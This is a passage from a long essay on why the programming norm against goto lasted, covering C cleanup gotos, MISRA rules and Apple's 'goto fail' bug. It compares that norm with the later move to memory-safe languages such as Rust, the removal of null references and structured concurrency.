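The researchers decided which language each group used, so this study avoids the main weakness of Shapiro's. But it covered only one short program, chosen to suit an exit in the middle, so it did not test whether early exits cause trouble in long programs. Roberts looked for evidence that they do and found only assertions. In the three years after Stanford added early exits to its introductory course, more than 2,500 students took the course, and the teaching assistants reported no overuse of early exits.

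### Fashion or reasonable judgement?

Experiments cannot explain why programmers gave up goto, because most came too late. When the public argument ended in the mid-1970s, the main published experiment was a small one in which beginners programmed a mechanical hare. By the time of Vessey and Weber's review, IBM had been training its staff in structured programming for a decade, and FORTRAN had a block if-then-else.

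One explanation is that programmers followed fashion. Fenton and colleagues describe a common pattern in software research, which they call "analytical advocacy research". Researchers describe a new idea, work out its benefits by reasoning and recommend it to practitioners. Others reach the same conclusion by similar reasoning, and in time their agreement comes to look like evidence. Love complained in 1977 that people adopted new techniques and built them into languages without properly evaluating them.

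An experiment can also start a fashion. Fenton and colleagues describe one in which Shneiderman and his colleagues found flow charts no more helpful than pseudocode, an informal outline of a program in words. Textbooks then largely abandoned flow charts. Some years later, David Scanlan ran a different experiment and found flow charts clearly better. Waiting for a study of goto and acting on the first one might not have given programmers a more reliable answer.

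The other explanation is that programmers had good enough reasons without experiments. A reader can see that a jump into the middle of a loop makes it harder to know what is true at that point in the program. Programmers would need an experiment to learn how often this difficulty causes trouble and how much time it wastes, but not to know that it exists. They could also try avoiding goto in their next program with little effort, and return to their old habits if it did not help.

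Daily experience was less reliable than people thought at the time. Someone who tries a new method is also gaining experience, and probably expects the method to work. Even IBM's Federal Systems Division, which had started collecting project data with a 105-question survey, relied partly on shared impressions. Its programmers had worried that structured code would run slowly or use too much memory. Baker admitted it was hard to verify the advantages with figures, but wrote that "a working consensus has arisen" that the extra thought it required was worthwhile.

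For unrestricted jumps, the second explanation is more convincing. Critics had identified a specific problem, defenders of goto such as Hopkins agreed that most programs had far too many gotos, and most of the later experiments supported the critics, if weakly. Vessey and Weber wrote that they believed "intuitively" in the nested form, though they did not think anyone had proved it better.

Fashion had more to do with the strict rule against early exits. Dijkstra's argument did not require that rule, and the studies by Shapiro and by Soloway and colleagues counted against it. Baker had already warned of a "purist syndrome", in which programmers aimed for perfectly structured code even where using a goto to leave a finished search would have been easier to read. When Roberts published a textbook in the mid-1990s that taught students to leave a loop from the middle, one reviewer called this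 "akin to using the proverbial goto", and another called it "unacceptable".

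## Why did some uses of goto survive?

Most surviving gotos are in C programs, and most of those handle errors. When a task fails partway through, the program jumps forward to code that undoes the steps already taken. C has no convenient alternative, and these jumps cause little of the confusion that Dijkstra described. Several organizations wrote rules that permit them within limits. In 2023, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to replace them.

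### Undoing the steps already taken

Suppose a shop's till needs the sales file, some memory and the printer before it can open. If the printer doesn't respond, the program should give back the memory and close the file. A C programmer might write:

```
int start_till(void)
{
    if (open_sales_file() != OK) goto failed;
    if (reserve_memory() != OK)  goto undo_file;
    if (connect_printer() != OK) goto undo_memory;
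    return OK;

undo_memory:
    release_memory();
undo_file:
    close_sales_file();
failed:
    return ERROR;
}
```

Here "!=" means "is not equal to". If the printer fails, the program jumps to "undo_memory", releases the memory, continues to the next lines, closes the file and returns an error. If the memory is unavailable, the program jumps to "undo_file" and skips the release. The undo steps are in the reverse order of the steps above them.

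Dijkstra's objection hardly applies to this function. A reader can tell from the code that at "undo_file" the file is open and the program holds no other resources, whether execution jumped there or continued from the line above. Every jump goes forward, so no hidden loop can form, and each one is a kind of early exit that C has no special syntax for.

Programmers can avoid these gotos by nesting the conditions:

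```
if (open_sales_file() == OK) {
    if (reserve_memory() == OK) {
        if (connect_printer() == OK)
            return OK;
        release_memory();
    }
    close_sales_file();
}
return ERROR;
```

With three steps, this is at least as clear. In *Use of Goto in Systems Code*, Regehr compares a similar pair and expects a decent compiler to produce nearly the same machine code for both. Regehr still prefers the goto version, perhaps because the main part of the function needs less indentation. The goto version's advantage grows with the number of steps, and Regehr found a chain of ten in Linux.

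One reader of Regehr's post suggested calling a single function after any failure to undo every step. That works only if each undo step is safe to run when the matching step never happened, and Regehr guessed that many existing undo steps are not. The programmer could also repeat the undo lines before every return, but would then have to keep several copies consistent.

Java programmers have better choices than goto. They can put the risky steps in one block, the error handling in a second, and the cleanup in a third, marked "finally", which runs however the first one ends. C has nothing similar, and its "break" leaves only the innermost loop. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion, *Structure vs purism*, the Linux developer H. Peter Anvin called goto "really the only sane way in C" to write code that assumes success and backs out on failure.

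### What two million C files contain

The survey by Nagappan and colleagues also shows how common this pattern is. It covered C files from 11,627 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found gotos in about one file in nine. Operating-system and driver code made up 21 per cent of all the files but 69 per cent of the files with a goto. Such code constantly acquires resources it must later release.

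Nagappan and colleagues randomly sampled 384 files that contained gotos and read one function from each to see what the gotos were for.

| What the function used goto for | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Handling errors | 80% |
| Cleanup that also runs when nothing has failed | 40% |
| Leaving a loop | 10% |
| Building a loop | 9% |
| Jumping onwards from code that another goto leads to | 6% |

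A function could count in several rows, and each figure has a margin of about five percentage points. The till function would count as error handling but not as cleanup, because a successful run never reaches its undo steps. Ninety per cent of the functions had a forward jump and 14 per cent a backward one. The code under the labels was typically four lines long.

Nagappan and colleagues also examined six large projects for 180 days after a release. In four of them, no bug fix removed or altered a goto, although other changes did in all but one of the four, the image editor GIMP. In the other two projects, they read the bug fixes that removed or altered a goto and found that the goto had not caused any of the bugs.

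This is a lenient test of harm. If a programmer forgets to release a resource in the code under a label, the fix adds a line there and leaves the goto alone, so the study would not count the bug. In *Goto in C* (2016), Wilson gave the study too much credit by presenting it as a case of researchers using data to settle the question.

The study also cannot show that the norm made programmers careful. Nagappan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that programmers used goto differently before Dijkstra's letter, and that the discipline may have come from experience. C itself may explain some of the discipline, since its goto cannot leave a function and its loops remove the most common reason to jump backwards. The long programs that Zelkowitz counted in 1976 had far more gotos than while loops, which suggests that some people once used goto quite differently. But those programs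 were in another language and came from other kinds of work. To separate the norm's influence from other causes, researchers would at least have to ask programmers why they write as they do.

### Writing the exceptions down

*Linux kernel coding style*, the style guide in the Linux kernel documentation, acknowledges that some people deprecate goto but recommends it when a function exits from several places and has common work to do, such as cleanup. The guide calls style "very personal" and sets out what its author expects of any code he has to maintain.

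In 2013 Carpenter added a sentence telling programmers to return directly if there is nothing to clean up. Some had been jumping to a label that did nothing except return. Carpenter partly blamed these unnecessary gotos on other projects' rule of "one return statement per function", a strict form of structured programming that came from the campaign against goto.

MISRA C, a set of rules for C in cars and other safety-critical products, is more formal. It discourages goto altogether, then restricts whatever gotos remain. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 15.1* and the company's pages on three related rules describe how its checking software applies them:

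| MISRA C rule | Status | Does the till function comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1: do not use goto | Advisory | No |
| 15.2: jump only forwards | Required | Yes |
| 15.3: jump only to a label in the same block or one that encloses it | Required | Yes |
| 15.4: end a loop with at most one break or goto | Advisory | Yes, it has no loop |

The till function breaks only an advisory rule, while a jump backwards or into the middle of a loop breaks a required one. A team can still break a rule if it records a "deviation" and gives its reasons, much as Mills's programmers at IBM had to document an unstructured program.

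Java's designers built replacements for the accepted uses of goto into the language. Java's "finally" blocks and early exits from named loops (written "break search" for a loop named "search") cover nearly all the uses that Nagappan and colleagues found common in C, so its programmers don't need permission to use goto.

### Was goto to blame for "goto fail"?

In February 2014 Apple repaired a serious flaw in how iPhones and Macs checked the identity of secure websites. Simplified, the faulty code looked like this:

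```
    if ((err = add_to_hash(params)) != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
    if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
        goto fail;
    err = check_signature();
fail:
    release_buffers();
    return err;
```

Somebody had duplicated a "goto fail" line. In C, an "if" without braces controls only the next statement, so the second "goto fail" ran every time, even though it was indented as if it were part of the "if". The program therefore skipped the signature check, and because the previous step had succeeded, "err" was zero, which meant success. Anyone able to intercept the connection could pose as a secure website.

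The jumps in the flawed code were simple. They all led forward to one cleanup label, and they would have satisfied MISRA's two required rules on goto. Nagappan and colleagues mention the flaw in passing as an example of the complex use of goto that Dijkstra feared, although they found this pattern mostly harmless in the same study. A duplicated "return err" would also have skipped the check. Braces around the first goto would have made a second one inside them harmless, and a test with a false signature would have exposed the flaw.

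The way Apple used the pattern did contribute. Successful and failed runs ended at the same label, and the function returned whatever "err" held at the time. In the till function, only failures reach the labels, and the function then always returns an error. A stray goto would stop the till from opening, and somebody would notice.

Linux programmers make a related mistake. When a check fails, the program jumps to the cleanup code, but the programmer forgot to set the error code first, so the function returns success. A commenter called error27, who wrote a bug checker for the kernel, describes this mistake in a comment on *Scope-based resource management for the kernel* (2023). In an earlier comment, on *Kernel quality control, or the lack thereof* (2018), error27 blamed the single-return style for such bugs, arguing that a "goto out" might do many things or nothing, while a direct return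 with an error code is unambiguous.

### Replacements for the cleanup goto

Some C programmers have had an alternative to goto for years. The GCC compiler has let programmers attach a cleanup function to a variable since 2003, and the Clang compiler since 2009 (Chaiken, 2026, *Automating Release of Resources in C*). The function runs automatically however execution leaves the block containing the variable. Chaiken counted 5,852 uses of one such cleanup in systemd, the program that starts up many Linux systems, compared with 2,633 gotos.

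The kernel's developers adopted the idea in 2023. In *Scope-based Resource Management*, Peter Zijlstra offered 57 changes, mostly to functions that contained gotos, and wrote that removing goto was a big reason he had started. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, liked the notation but found what looked like "horrible bugs" in the conversions. He limited future batches to ten changes and told developers to convert only plain jumps out of a block and to take "a big step back" if they saw a "goto repeat". Torvalds (2023) accepted the new tools in July without any of the conversions.

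The kernel's guidance has since turned against using goto for cleanup. *Scope-based Cleanup Helpers*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls the pattern "notorious for introducing subtle resource leaks" and asks programmers never to mix goto and automatic cleanup in one function, because a goto can jump between blocks. It also warns that automatic cleanup can go wrong. Cleanups run in the reverse order of the declarations, so if a programmer declares a variable before taking a lock, the program may release the lock first and then alter shared data without it.

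Developers are converting the kernel piece by piece. Changes that Torvalds accepted for Linux 6.14, in early 2025, removed the remaining gotos from kprobes, a tool for inspecting a running kernel. That August, in the tracing code, Rostedt (2025) replaced gotos whose only purpose was to free a variable. *Automating Scope-Based Resource Cleanup with Coccinelle*, from the same year, presents a tool that makes such changes to locks wherever they are clearly safe. Muthama and Lawall counted 21,246 places that used one common type of lock and could still be converted, though many contain no goto.

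Some developers still prefer goto for complicated cleanup. Martin Petersen, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Golaszewski (2025), likes automatic cleanup for some errors but finds it harder to read than "a classic goto style unwind" when the cleanup is more than a simple release.

The kernel still has many gotos to replace. Just before the new tools arrived, *Source code review around jump label usage* (Elfring, 2023) listed about 58,000 kernel functions with jump labels, 70% of which had only one label. Regehr had earlier found about 100,000 gotos, but comparing a count of gotos with a count of functions can't show a trend. Goto use is shrinking in parts of the kernel, but nobody has yet shown by how much overall.

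Outside Linux, Chaiken notes that the version-control program git and the media library GStreamer have not switched because they must also work with Microsoft's compiler, which lacks the feature. A proposed addition to C called "defer" could solve this. *The Defer Technical Specification* (Meneide, 2025) describes it as a general "undo" mechanism. The programmer writes the undo step next to the step it reverses, and the program runs it at the end of the block.

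According to *Defer available in gcc and clang*, the specification for defer is complete and going through publication by ISO, the international standards body, and programmers can use defer from version 22 of Clang. Defer is not yet part of the C standard itself. Aaron Ballman, a Clang developer, reviewed the change that added defer. He wrote in November 2025 that the team liked the feature, but that users would have to turn it on because a new keyword could break existing programs.

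### When the rule went too far

Other programmers treated the rule against goto as if it had no exceptions. Dijkstra had complained by 1974 that people were making a religion of it, and two decades later reviewers objected when Roberts taught students to use "break". Roberts answered that such critics confused what is sufficient with what is useful. FORTRAN's three-way IF and goto were sufficient for control flow. Similarly, the logical operation "nand" (not both) can express "and", "or" and "not", but nobody wants to program with it alone.

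Some programmers only appeared to obey the rule. A discussion titled *MISRA C 2012 rule 15.4 and replacing goto's with break's* concerns a loop that never repeats, written only so that "break" could jump to its end. One participant called such jumps "gotos disguised as break". Another, who had evidently helped write MISRA's rules, recommended that programmers understand the reason for a rule and record a deviation where necessary. One of Regehr's readers had used the same trick but gave it up because other people found it harder to understand than goto.

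The best-known protest against the rule to avoid goto was Frank Rubin's March 1987 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, "'GOTO Considered Harmful' Considered Harmful". Rubin compared the rule to "butchers banning knives because workers sometimes cut themselves". He put its cost to business at hundreds of millions of dollars but did not explain the figure. *The Great CACM GOTO Argument* (McCann, 2017) reprints the letter and many of the replies.

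Rubin had asked 13 expert programmers to print the number of the first row of a table that contains only zeros, if there is one. Three of them regularly used goto, and they wrote seven-line programs much like this:

```
for i = 1 to n
    for j = 1 to n
        if x[i,j] is not 0 then goto reject
    end for
    print i
    exit loop
reject:
end for
```

Of the ten programmers who normally avoided goto, eight wrote programs of 13 or 14 lines that used a true-or-false variable. The other two programs were wrong or far more complex. The goto users also finished sooner. But Rubin chose the problem, and it was a single small one in Pascal, which lacked early exits.

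Several replies made that last point. Donald Moore challenged language designers to keep goto but make it useless by providing something better for each situation where people need it. Chuck Musciano, a software engineer, solved the problem in C with two break statements and called the result "far more understandable" than either of Rubin's versions. As printed, though, both his program and the Pascal program in the same letter have the final test reversed, so they report the first row that is *not* all zeros. Steven Lott's version without goto never stops properly if no row is all zeros, as another reader complained.

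Dijkstra replied in August, pointing out errors in Rubin's two programs without goto but not arguing for a ban on the statement. One program missed an all-zero row at the end of the table, and the other failed for an empty table. Dijkstra then derived a solution from a general theorem about searching, applying it once to the rows and once within each row. He wrote that a competent professional should know the theorem and be able to prove it. He added that the quarrel over language features reminded him of the intellectual climate of 20 years before.

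Rubin admitted the first error and argued that programs without goto are no easier to check, since so many correspondents had missed the error. Rubin also judged 11 of the 13 original programs better than Dijkstra's. The exchange showed that people on both sides confidently judged the clarity of programs without noticing whether they worked, but it proved little about goto.

Rubin also argued that allowing goto can never make the best solution worse, since nobody has to use it. That is true for one program and one author. But people who read a program can rely on the absence of stray jumps only if everyone who works on it has accepted some limit on goto.

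### Did the exceptions weaken the norm?

The exceptions did let in some unnecessary gotos. In Nagappan and colleagues' sample, 9 per cent of functions used goto for a loop, although C has three kinds of loop, and Carpenter had to tell kernel programmers not to jump when there was nothing to clean up. Accepting the exceptions may also have reduced the pressure to find something better. GCC offered automatic cleanup 20 years before the kernel adopted it, though concerns such as compatibility may also have contributed to the delay.

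The exceptions seem to have made the norm easier to accept. Programmers who had no permitted way to exit early wrote extra variables and fake loops, which obeyed the rule but made the code worse. The exceptions for cleanup were also narrow enough to check. A colleague or a program can check whether a jump goes forward, whether its label is in an enclosing block, and whether it leads to cleanup code. Allowing such a jump doesn't require allowing a jump into the middle of a loop.

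The blog post *Goto Is Not A Horror* goes further and argues that the goto Dijkstra attacked no longer exists, because modern languages stop it from leaving a function or entering a loop. This is only partly true of C, which still allows jumps into a loop within the same function. The post holds that most code should do without goto, but it treats a goto in modern code as a sign of a highly skilled programmer who knew the rule and had a reason to break it.

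## Which conditions made the norm last?

The norm against goto lasted mainly because programmers had something better to use, and because the person who gave up goto was usually the one who benefited. The rule was also simple and easy to check, and people who ignored it did little harm to anyone else, but other campaigns in programming suggest that these features helped less. The most useful comparison is the effort to move programmers away from C and similar languages, in which a small mistake can let a program overwrite its own memory. Experts had warned of this danger for decades, but people who write operating systems began to leave C only after they had a practical replacement.

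### Eight conditions that could fail

Almost any list of causes will fit a single success. The list below therefore includes what would count against each condition, so that readers can test the conditions on other cases.

- Replacement: people could do nearly all their common tasks without the old primitive, in a language they were able to use. This fails if a common task had no workable alternative.
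- Direct gain: whoever paid for the change soon got more out of it than it cost. This fails if the benefit went mostly to other people.
- Visible breaches: a colleague or a simple tool could find every breach in the program's text. This fails if a breach shows up only when the program runs, or never.
- Simple rule: a manager who could not judge the code could still apply the rule. This fails if every case needs an expert.
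- Falling cost: better tools removed most of the loss of speed. This fails if people who comply still have noticeably slower programs.
- Defaults: newcomers complied without having to decide, because of how their language or their course worked. This fails if someone has to persuade each newcomer afresh.
- Exceptions: people could openly break the rule where it made no sense. This fails if the rule was absolute.
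- Harmless holdouts: somebody who kept to the old way did little damage to those who had changed. This fails if one holdout could undo the work of the others.

Part of the list follows the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) reviewed studies of how farmers, doctors and others took up new practices. Rogers concluded that a practice spreads faster if it has a clear advantage, fits the way people already work, is easy to understand, can be tried on a small scale and has visible results. Programmers could try avoiding goto in their next program, though doing so fitted badly with FORTRAN. Rogers later added that preventive practices tend to spread slowly, because their benefit is that something bad does not happen. Giving up goto might prevent later bugs, but it was only partly preventive because it also soon made programs easier to read.

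The conditions did not all hold for goto at the same time. Optimizing compilers were still rare when the public argument ended in the mid-1970s, so a falling speed penalty for avoiding goto cannot explain why people accepted the norm, though it can explain why later programmers had little reason to go back. Most of the language standards also changed after the argument was over, although Pascal and university courses were already shaping beginners' habits.

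APL, a language built around operations on whole lists of numbers, shows how much a replacement for goto can reduce the need for jumps. Hopkins pointed out that APL had no if-then-else and no loops, only function calls and a computed jump. Well-written APL functions still had few jumps, because a single operation on a list could replace a loop, so programmers seldom needed them.

A replacement for goto was not enough by itself. PL/I had loops and nested blocks, but the University of Maryland's users outside computer science still filled their long programs with gotos. Hopkins, who wanted to keep the statement, thought in 1972 that the rule against it was popular largely because it was simple and improved most programmers' code. This explanation is more convincing because it comes from an opponent of the rule.

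### Would a programmer have kept to it alone?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes customs from social norms. People follow a custom because it meets their own needs, as when they put up umbrellas in the rain, so a custom can survive even when others abandon it. People follow a social norm only if enough others follow it and expect them to do the same, so the norm can collapse once they stop believing that others will comply.

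By this test, avoiding unrestricted jumps was mostly a custom. Val Schorre planned programs without jumps from 1960, when hardly anyone expected it, and Wulf's colleagues chose to work in a language without goto while most programmers used FORTRAN. Avoiding jumps made their own programs easier to understand, whether or not other programmers did the same.

The strict rule against every early exit looks more like a social norm. Obeying it often made a program longer and no clearer, so the main reward was the approval of a teacher or reviewer. It is also the part that has faded, since most modern languages and many courses now allow early exits.

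Social pressure still helped the useful part of the norm spread. IBM's programmers had to justify their gotos before many of them had seen the benefit, and students avoided goto because a teacher told them to. Once they had tried the alternative, most had their own reason to keep avoiding goto.

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar course for norms among states, such as women's suffrage and limits on the conduct of war. Campaigners first persuade a few states, then many others follow in a cascade, partly to protect their reputations, and finally people take the norm for granted. Dijkstra and his circle were the campaigners against goto, and IBM and the universities began the cascade. By 1995 Java's designers could leave the statement out with little protest. These stages fit the sequence well but do not explain why programmers went along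 when many campaigners' audiences do not. Reputation probably mattered less to programmers than it does to governments, because programmers could see the benefit for themselves.

How much a programmer gained by avoiding goto may have depended on what other programmers did. In *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), the Python programmer Nathaniel J. Smith argues that merely having goto in a language "makes everything harder to use", even for people who avoid it. If a function from someone else's library can jump anywhere, a programmer who calls it cannot be sure that execution will come back.

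How far this is true depends on the language. In ALGOL and PL/I a jump could leave the procedure that contained it, and in COBOL a GO TO could lead to almost any paragraph of the program. A FORTRAN GO TO could not leave its own subroutine, so a colleague's tangled subroutine was unpleasant to repair but did not make the control flow in other subroutines harder to follow. Modern languages that keep goto confine it in the same way, as Smith acknowledges. Programmers working on the same procedure did depend on one another's restraint, but they were usually a small group who could talk to each other, and they did not need the whole profession to comply.

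### How a program overwrites its own memory

A program in C can write to memory that it never meant to touch. Dan Wallach, who runs a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, gives an example in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026). Slightly simplified, it checks a password:

```
char buff[8];
int success = 0;

strcpy(buff, input);
if (strcmp(buff, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)
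    success = 1;
if (success)
    printf("Welcome!\n");
```

The variable "buff" has room for eight characters. The function "strcpy" copies whatever the user typed into it, without checking that it fits, and "strcmp" compares the result with the password. If someone types twenty characters, the first eight fill "buff" and the rest go into the memory that follows, where the program may be keeping "success". C treats any number except zero as true, so the program welcomes the stranger. (Even the correct password is one byte too long, since C marks the end of every text with an extra zero.)

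This is a buffer overflow. In another common flaw, use after free, a program gives back a piece of memory and later uses it again, when something else may be stored there. A language is memory-safe if it rules out both kinds of error and a few related ones.

The objection to C resembles Dijkstra's objection to goto. A faulty write anywhere in a large program can alter data anywhere else, so a reader cannot fully trust what a few lines seem to do. A search for lines that change "success" finds two, and neither explains how the stranger got in. But while a search for the word "goto" finds every jump, no simple search finds every copy that might be too long, because most uses of "strcpy" look the same whether they are safe or not.

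### Decades of warnings

Hoare complained about this in his Turing Award lecture in 1980. His ALGOL compiler of the early 1960s checked every array position while the program ran. When he later asked customers whether they wanted to turn the checks off for speed, they unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors occurred. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that other language designers still had not learned the lesson.

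In 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread itself across the internet, got into some machines through a buffer overflow. In 1996 Aleph One explained the method step by step in "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit". Wallach notes that attacks of this kind continue, and that Microsoft and Google trace 60 to 70 per cent of their security vulnerabilities to memory errors.

Programmers responded mostly by trying to make C safer. Wallach lists twelve remedies under the heading "We've tried everything!" They include training, coding guidelines, tools that search for errors, and fuzzing, which feeds a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Others limit the damage, for example by running part of a web browser in a sandbox, where it can reach little else. Each remedy helps, but C programmers can still make the original mistake.

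Programmers could already have switched to Java or many other memory-safe languages, but those rely on a garbage collector, which finds unused memory while the program runs. A garbage collector takes extra memory and can interrupt the program at awkward moments, so these languages suit a payroll system better than the core of an operating system. Ada, a language from the early 1980s, was a partial replacement that checked array positions without needing a garbage collector. The US Defense Department required Ada for much of its own software from 1987 until 1997, but by then few programmers elsewhere had taken it up.

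### Rust and its marked exceptions

Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, gave systems programmers a more complete replacement. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after the owner has released it. The running program checks any array positions that the compiler cannot check in advance. Wallach describes Rust's speed and memory use as competitive with C's.

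Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling an existing C library, still need operations that the compiler cannot verify. A Rust programmer puts these in a block marked "unsafe". The mark permits a few extra operations while leaving most of the compiler's checks on, and it shows reviewers where to look for errors.

Google began adding Rust to Android, its phone operating system, as an alternative to C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks and that a complete ban on unsafe code would be unworkable. Google instead teaches programmers to keep each unsafe piece small and wrap it in code that others can safely use. This resembles the rules that let C programmers use goto for cleanup, except that the Rust compiler requires unsafe code to be marked.

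The exceptions carry some risk. In 2025 Google found a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code that handles a type of image file. It fixed the error before releasing the code. Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting the error anyway, because it places guard areas around large blocks of memory.

### What Google gained

Memory errors in Android have become much less common. According to ThreatDown, a security company, Google counted 223 of them in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The Hacker News (2025) puts Google's count for 2024 at fewer than 50. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that it dropped below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

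Google achieved this by concentrating on new code, where undiscovered errors are most common, and leaving most of Android's old C and C++ in place. By 2025 its programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the system each year, after subtracting deletions. Rust was not the only cause, since Google also hardened its memory allocator and used other safe languages.

Vander Stoep also compares how often the errors occur. The image-file flaw is the only one found in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, while Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a weak basis for a rate, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust code had four more undiscovered flaws, its rate would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

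For the question of why a norm lasts, the figures on daily work matter more. Google compared changes of similar size by Android's own programmers, many of whom write both languages:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later withdrawn | About a quarter as many |

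Security teams usually have to ask programmers to work more slowly for a benefit they may never see, but here the programmers saved time. Google did not assign the work at random, though, and new Rust components may be easier to change than old C++ ones. Google also has an interest in its policy succeeding, as IBM did when it reported on structured programming. The comparison is still much better evidence than any the opponents of goto had in 1975, because it covers three years of ordinary work.

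### Why governments joined in

Programmers who kept using goto mostly made work for themselves and their colleagues, but a memory error can harm people who have never heard of the program. Wallach mentions Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, a free library that protects connections to websites. The code didn't check a length supplied by the other computer, so an attacker could ask for more data than existed and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. Companies worldwide had to repair their servers because of a mistake by a small volunteer project.

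This is a standard reason for governments to step in. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organizations to move to memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023, the NSA and international partners called on software makers to publish plans for switching. In October 2024, further American guidance described it as dangerous for makers of critical software to have no such plan by the start of 2026.

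These documents put pressure on companies but did not compel them. In June 2025, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a guide that asks organizations to consider whether adopting memory-safe languages is practical for them. NSA (2025) stresses that they need not rewrite all their existing code. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" against memory errors. But according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, the guide also accepts that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities".

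It is hard to tell how much the governments' pressure achieved. Android's memory errors were already falling by 2022. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* recounts that Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas made the case for Rust in the Linux kernel in 2019, when they told a Linux security conference that memory errors caused about two-thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities. The governments seem to have joined a change already under way, though their advice may have given managers a reason to pay for it.

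### The position in 2026

Linux is still written almost entirely in C, but its developers have committed to Rust. In April 2025 the kernel had about 34 million lines of C and only 25,000 of Rust, according to Slashdot. That December its developers stopped treating Rust as a trial. The message proposing the change, which LWN published, reads "The experiment is done, i.e. Rust is here to stay". DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* reports that the maintainer of the graphics drivers expected to require Rust for new drivers in about a year.

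In June 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said that some parts of it would accept new drivers only in Rust. He had been sceptical of the language until he used it. Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026) summarizes his talk. Kernel developers fix about 13 vulnerabilities a day, mostly small slips such as unchecked pointers, forgotten unlocks and careless cleanup. He thinks Rust would have caught 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities he has seen in 25 years. This is one expert's estimate, but few people have read as many vulnerability reports.

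Readers who commented on the talk still disagreed. One wrote that C "does exactly what you tell it to do", while Rust feels like a constant argument with the compiler. Another suggested using AI to clean up the errors instead of "tying their hands with a language that limits them". Programmers made much the same complaint about losing goto.

The largest obstacle is existing code. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost a trillion dollars, or $1,000 a line. A volunteer who maintains an old C library would bear such a cost while strangers got most of the benefit. Google has a clearer reason to pay, because it both writes much of Android and has to deal with the faults in it.

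A tool can translate C into Rust mechanically, but the result may be no safer. Wallach shows a three-line program that greets the user by name. The automatic translation runs to more than thirty lines, puts the important parts in unsafe code and still fails, as the original did, when the user gives no name. For a similar reason, Dijkstra had warned against removing gotos mechanically. Google's language model Gemini did much better, turning the password program into short, safe Rust.

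DARPA began paying six teams in June 2025 to automate such translations. In February 2026 Wallach thought it was too early to say which approach was winning. Even if a translation is good, the people who maintain the original need evidence that it does the same job, and many old programs lack the tests that would provide it.

### Null references

Programmers came to regret another primitive, the null reference. A reference tells a program where to find a piece of data, and a null reference points to nothing. A program that tries to follow one usually crashes. Hoare added null references to a version of ALGOL in 1965, by his own account "simply because it was so easy to implement". In 2009 he called them his "billion-dollar mistake".

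In many languages any reference might be null, and the code does not show which ones can be. In newer languages such as Swift, Kotlin and Rust, an ordinary reference is never null. If a value may be missing, the programmer has to say so in its type, and the compiler requires code to handle the missing case.

Rust also allows an exception to this rule, called "unwrap", where the programmer asserts that a value is present and accepts that the program will stop if it is not. Wallach mentions that an unwrap led to an outage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, in November 2025. But programmers can search Rust code for "unwrap", while C has no similar word marking where a program uses a pointer that may be null.

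Designers of newer languages stopped allowing null references by default, so hardly anyone had to campaign against them among working programmers. People who chose those languages for other reasons got the benefit too. Java still has null references, and C# offers checks that older projects can leave off. The new default has spread mainly with new languages, much as the lack of goto spread with Java.

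### Background tasks

Programs often do several things at once, such as downloading a file while the user keeps typing. In the language Go, the "go" statement starts a task in the background while the program continues with the next line. Smith argues that this is a form of goto, because the new task jumps away and nothing in the code shows when it will finish.

Suppose a function opens a file, calls another function to process it and then closes the file. If the second function has started a background task, the task may still be reading the file when the first function closes it. A programmer can find this out only by reading the second function and everything it calls. If the task fails, many systems also lose the error, because no part of the program is waiting for the result.

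Smith's replacement is a block called a nursery. A task can start only inside a nursery, and the program cannot leave the block until every task in it has ended, so the file stays open long enough. An error can also pass to the code that opened the nursery. The general approach is called structured concurrency, a term the blog post *Structured concurrency & Go* credits to another programmer, Martin Sustrik.

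The nursery also has an exception. A function can start a task that outlives it if the caller passes it a nursery, and a reader can see this in the call. Smith gives one example of the benefit, a method for connecting quickly to a server. The best version using an older library took almost 600 lines and still had an error, while Smith's was less than a fifteenth as long. Smith invented the nursery and chose this example, and says that only wide use can show whether nurseries work.

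The idea was well received. *New blog post* (Smith, 2018) quotes Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, as responding that he would like to see a formal proposal. Kotlin, Swift and Python all added forms of structured concurrency between 2018 and 2022, but each also kept a way to start a task that nothing waits for. Existing libraries are one reason. Members of a group working on Rust remarked in their *Reading notes* on Smith's essay that their main tools dated from 2016, before the idea was popular.

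Holdouts matter more here than they did with goto, because one library that starts hidden tasks can break the guarantee for every program that uses it. That is why Smith wants to remove the old primitives altogether. So far, most languages offer the structured form but let programmers choose whether to use it.

### Two proposals that did not catch on

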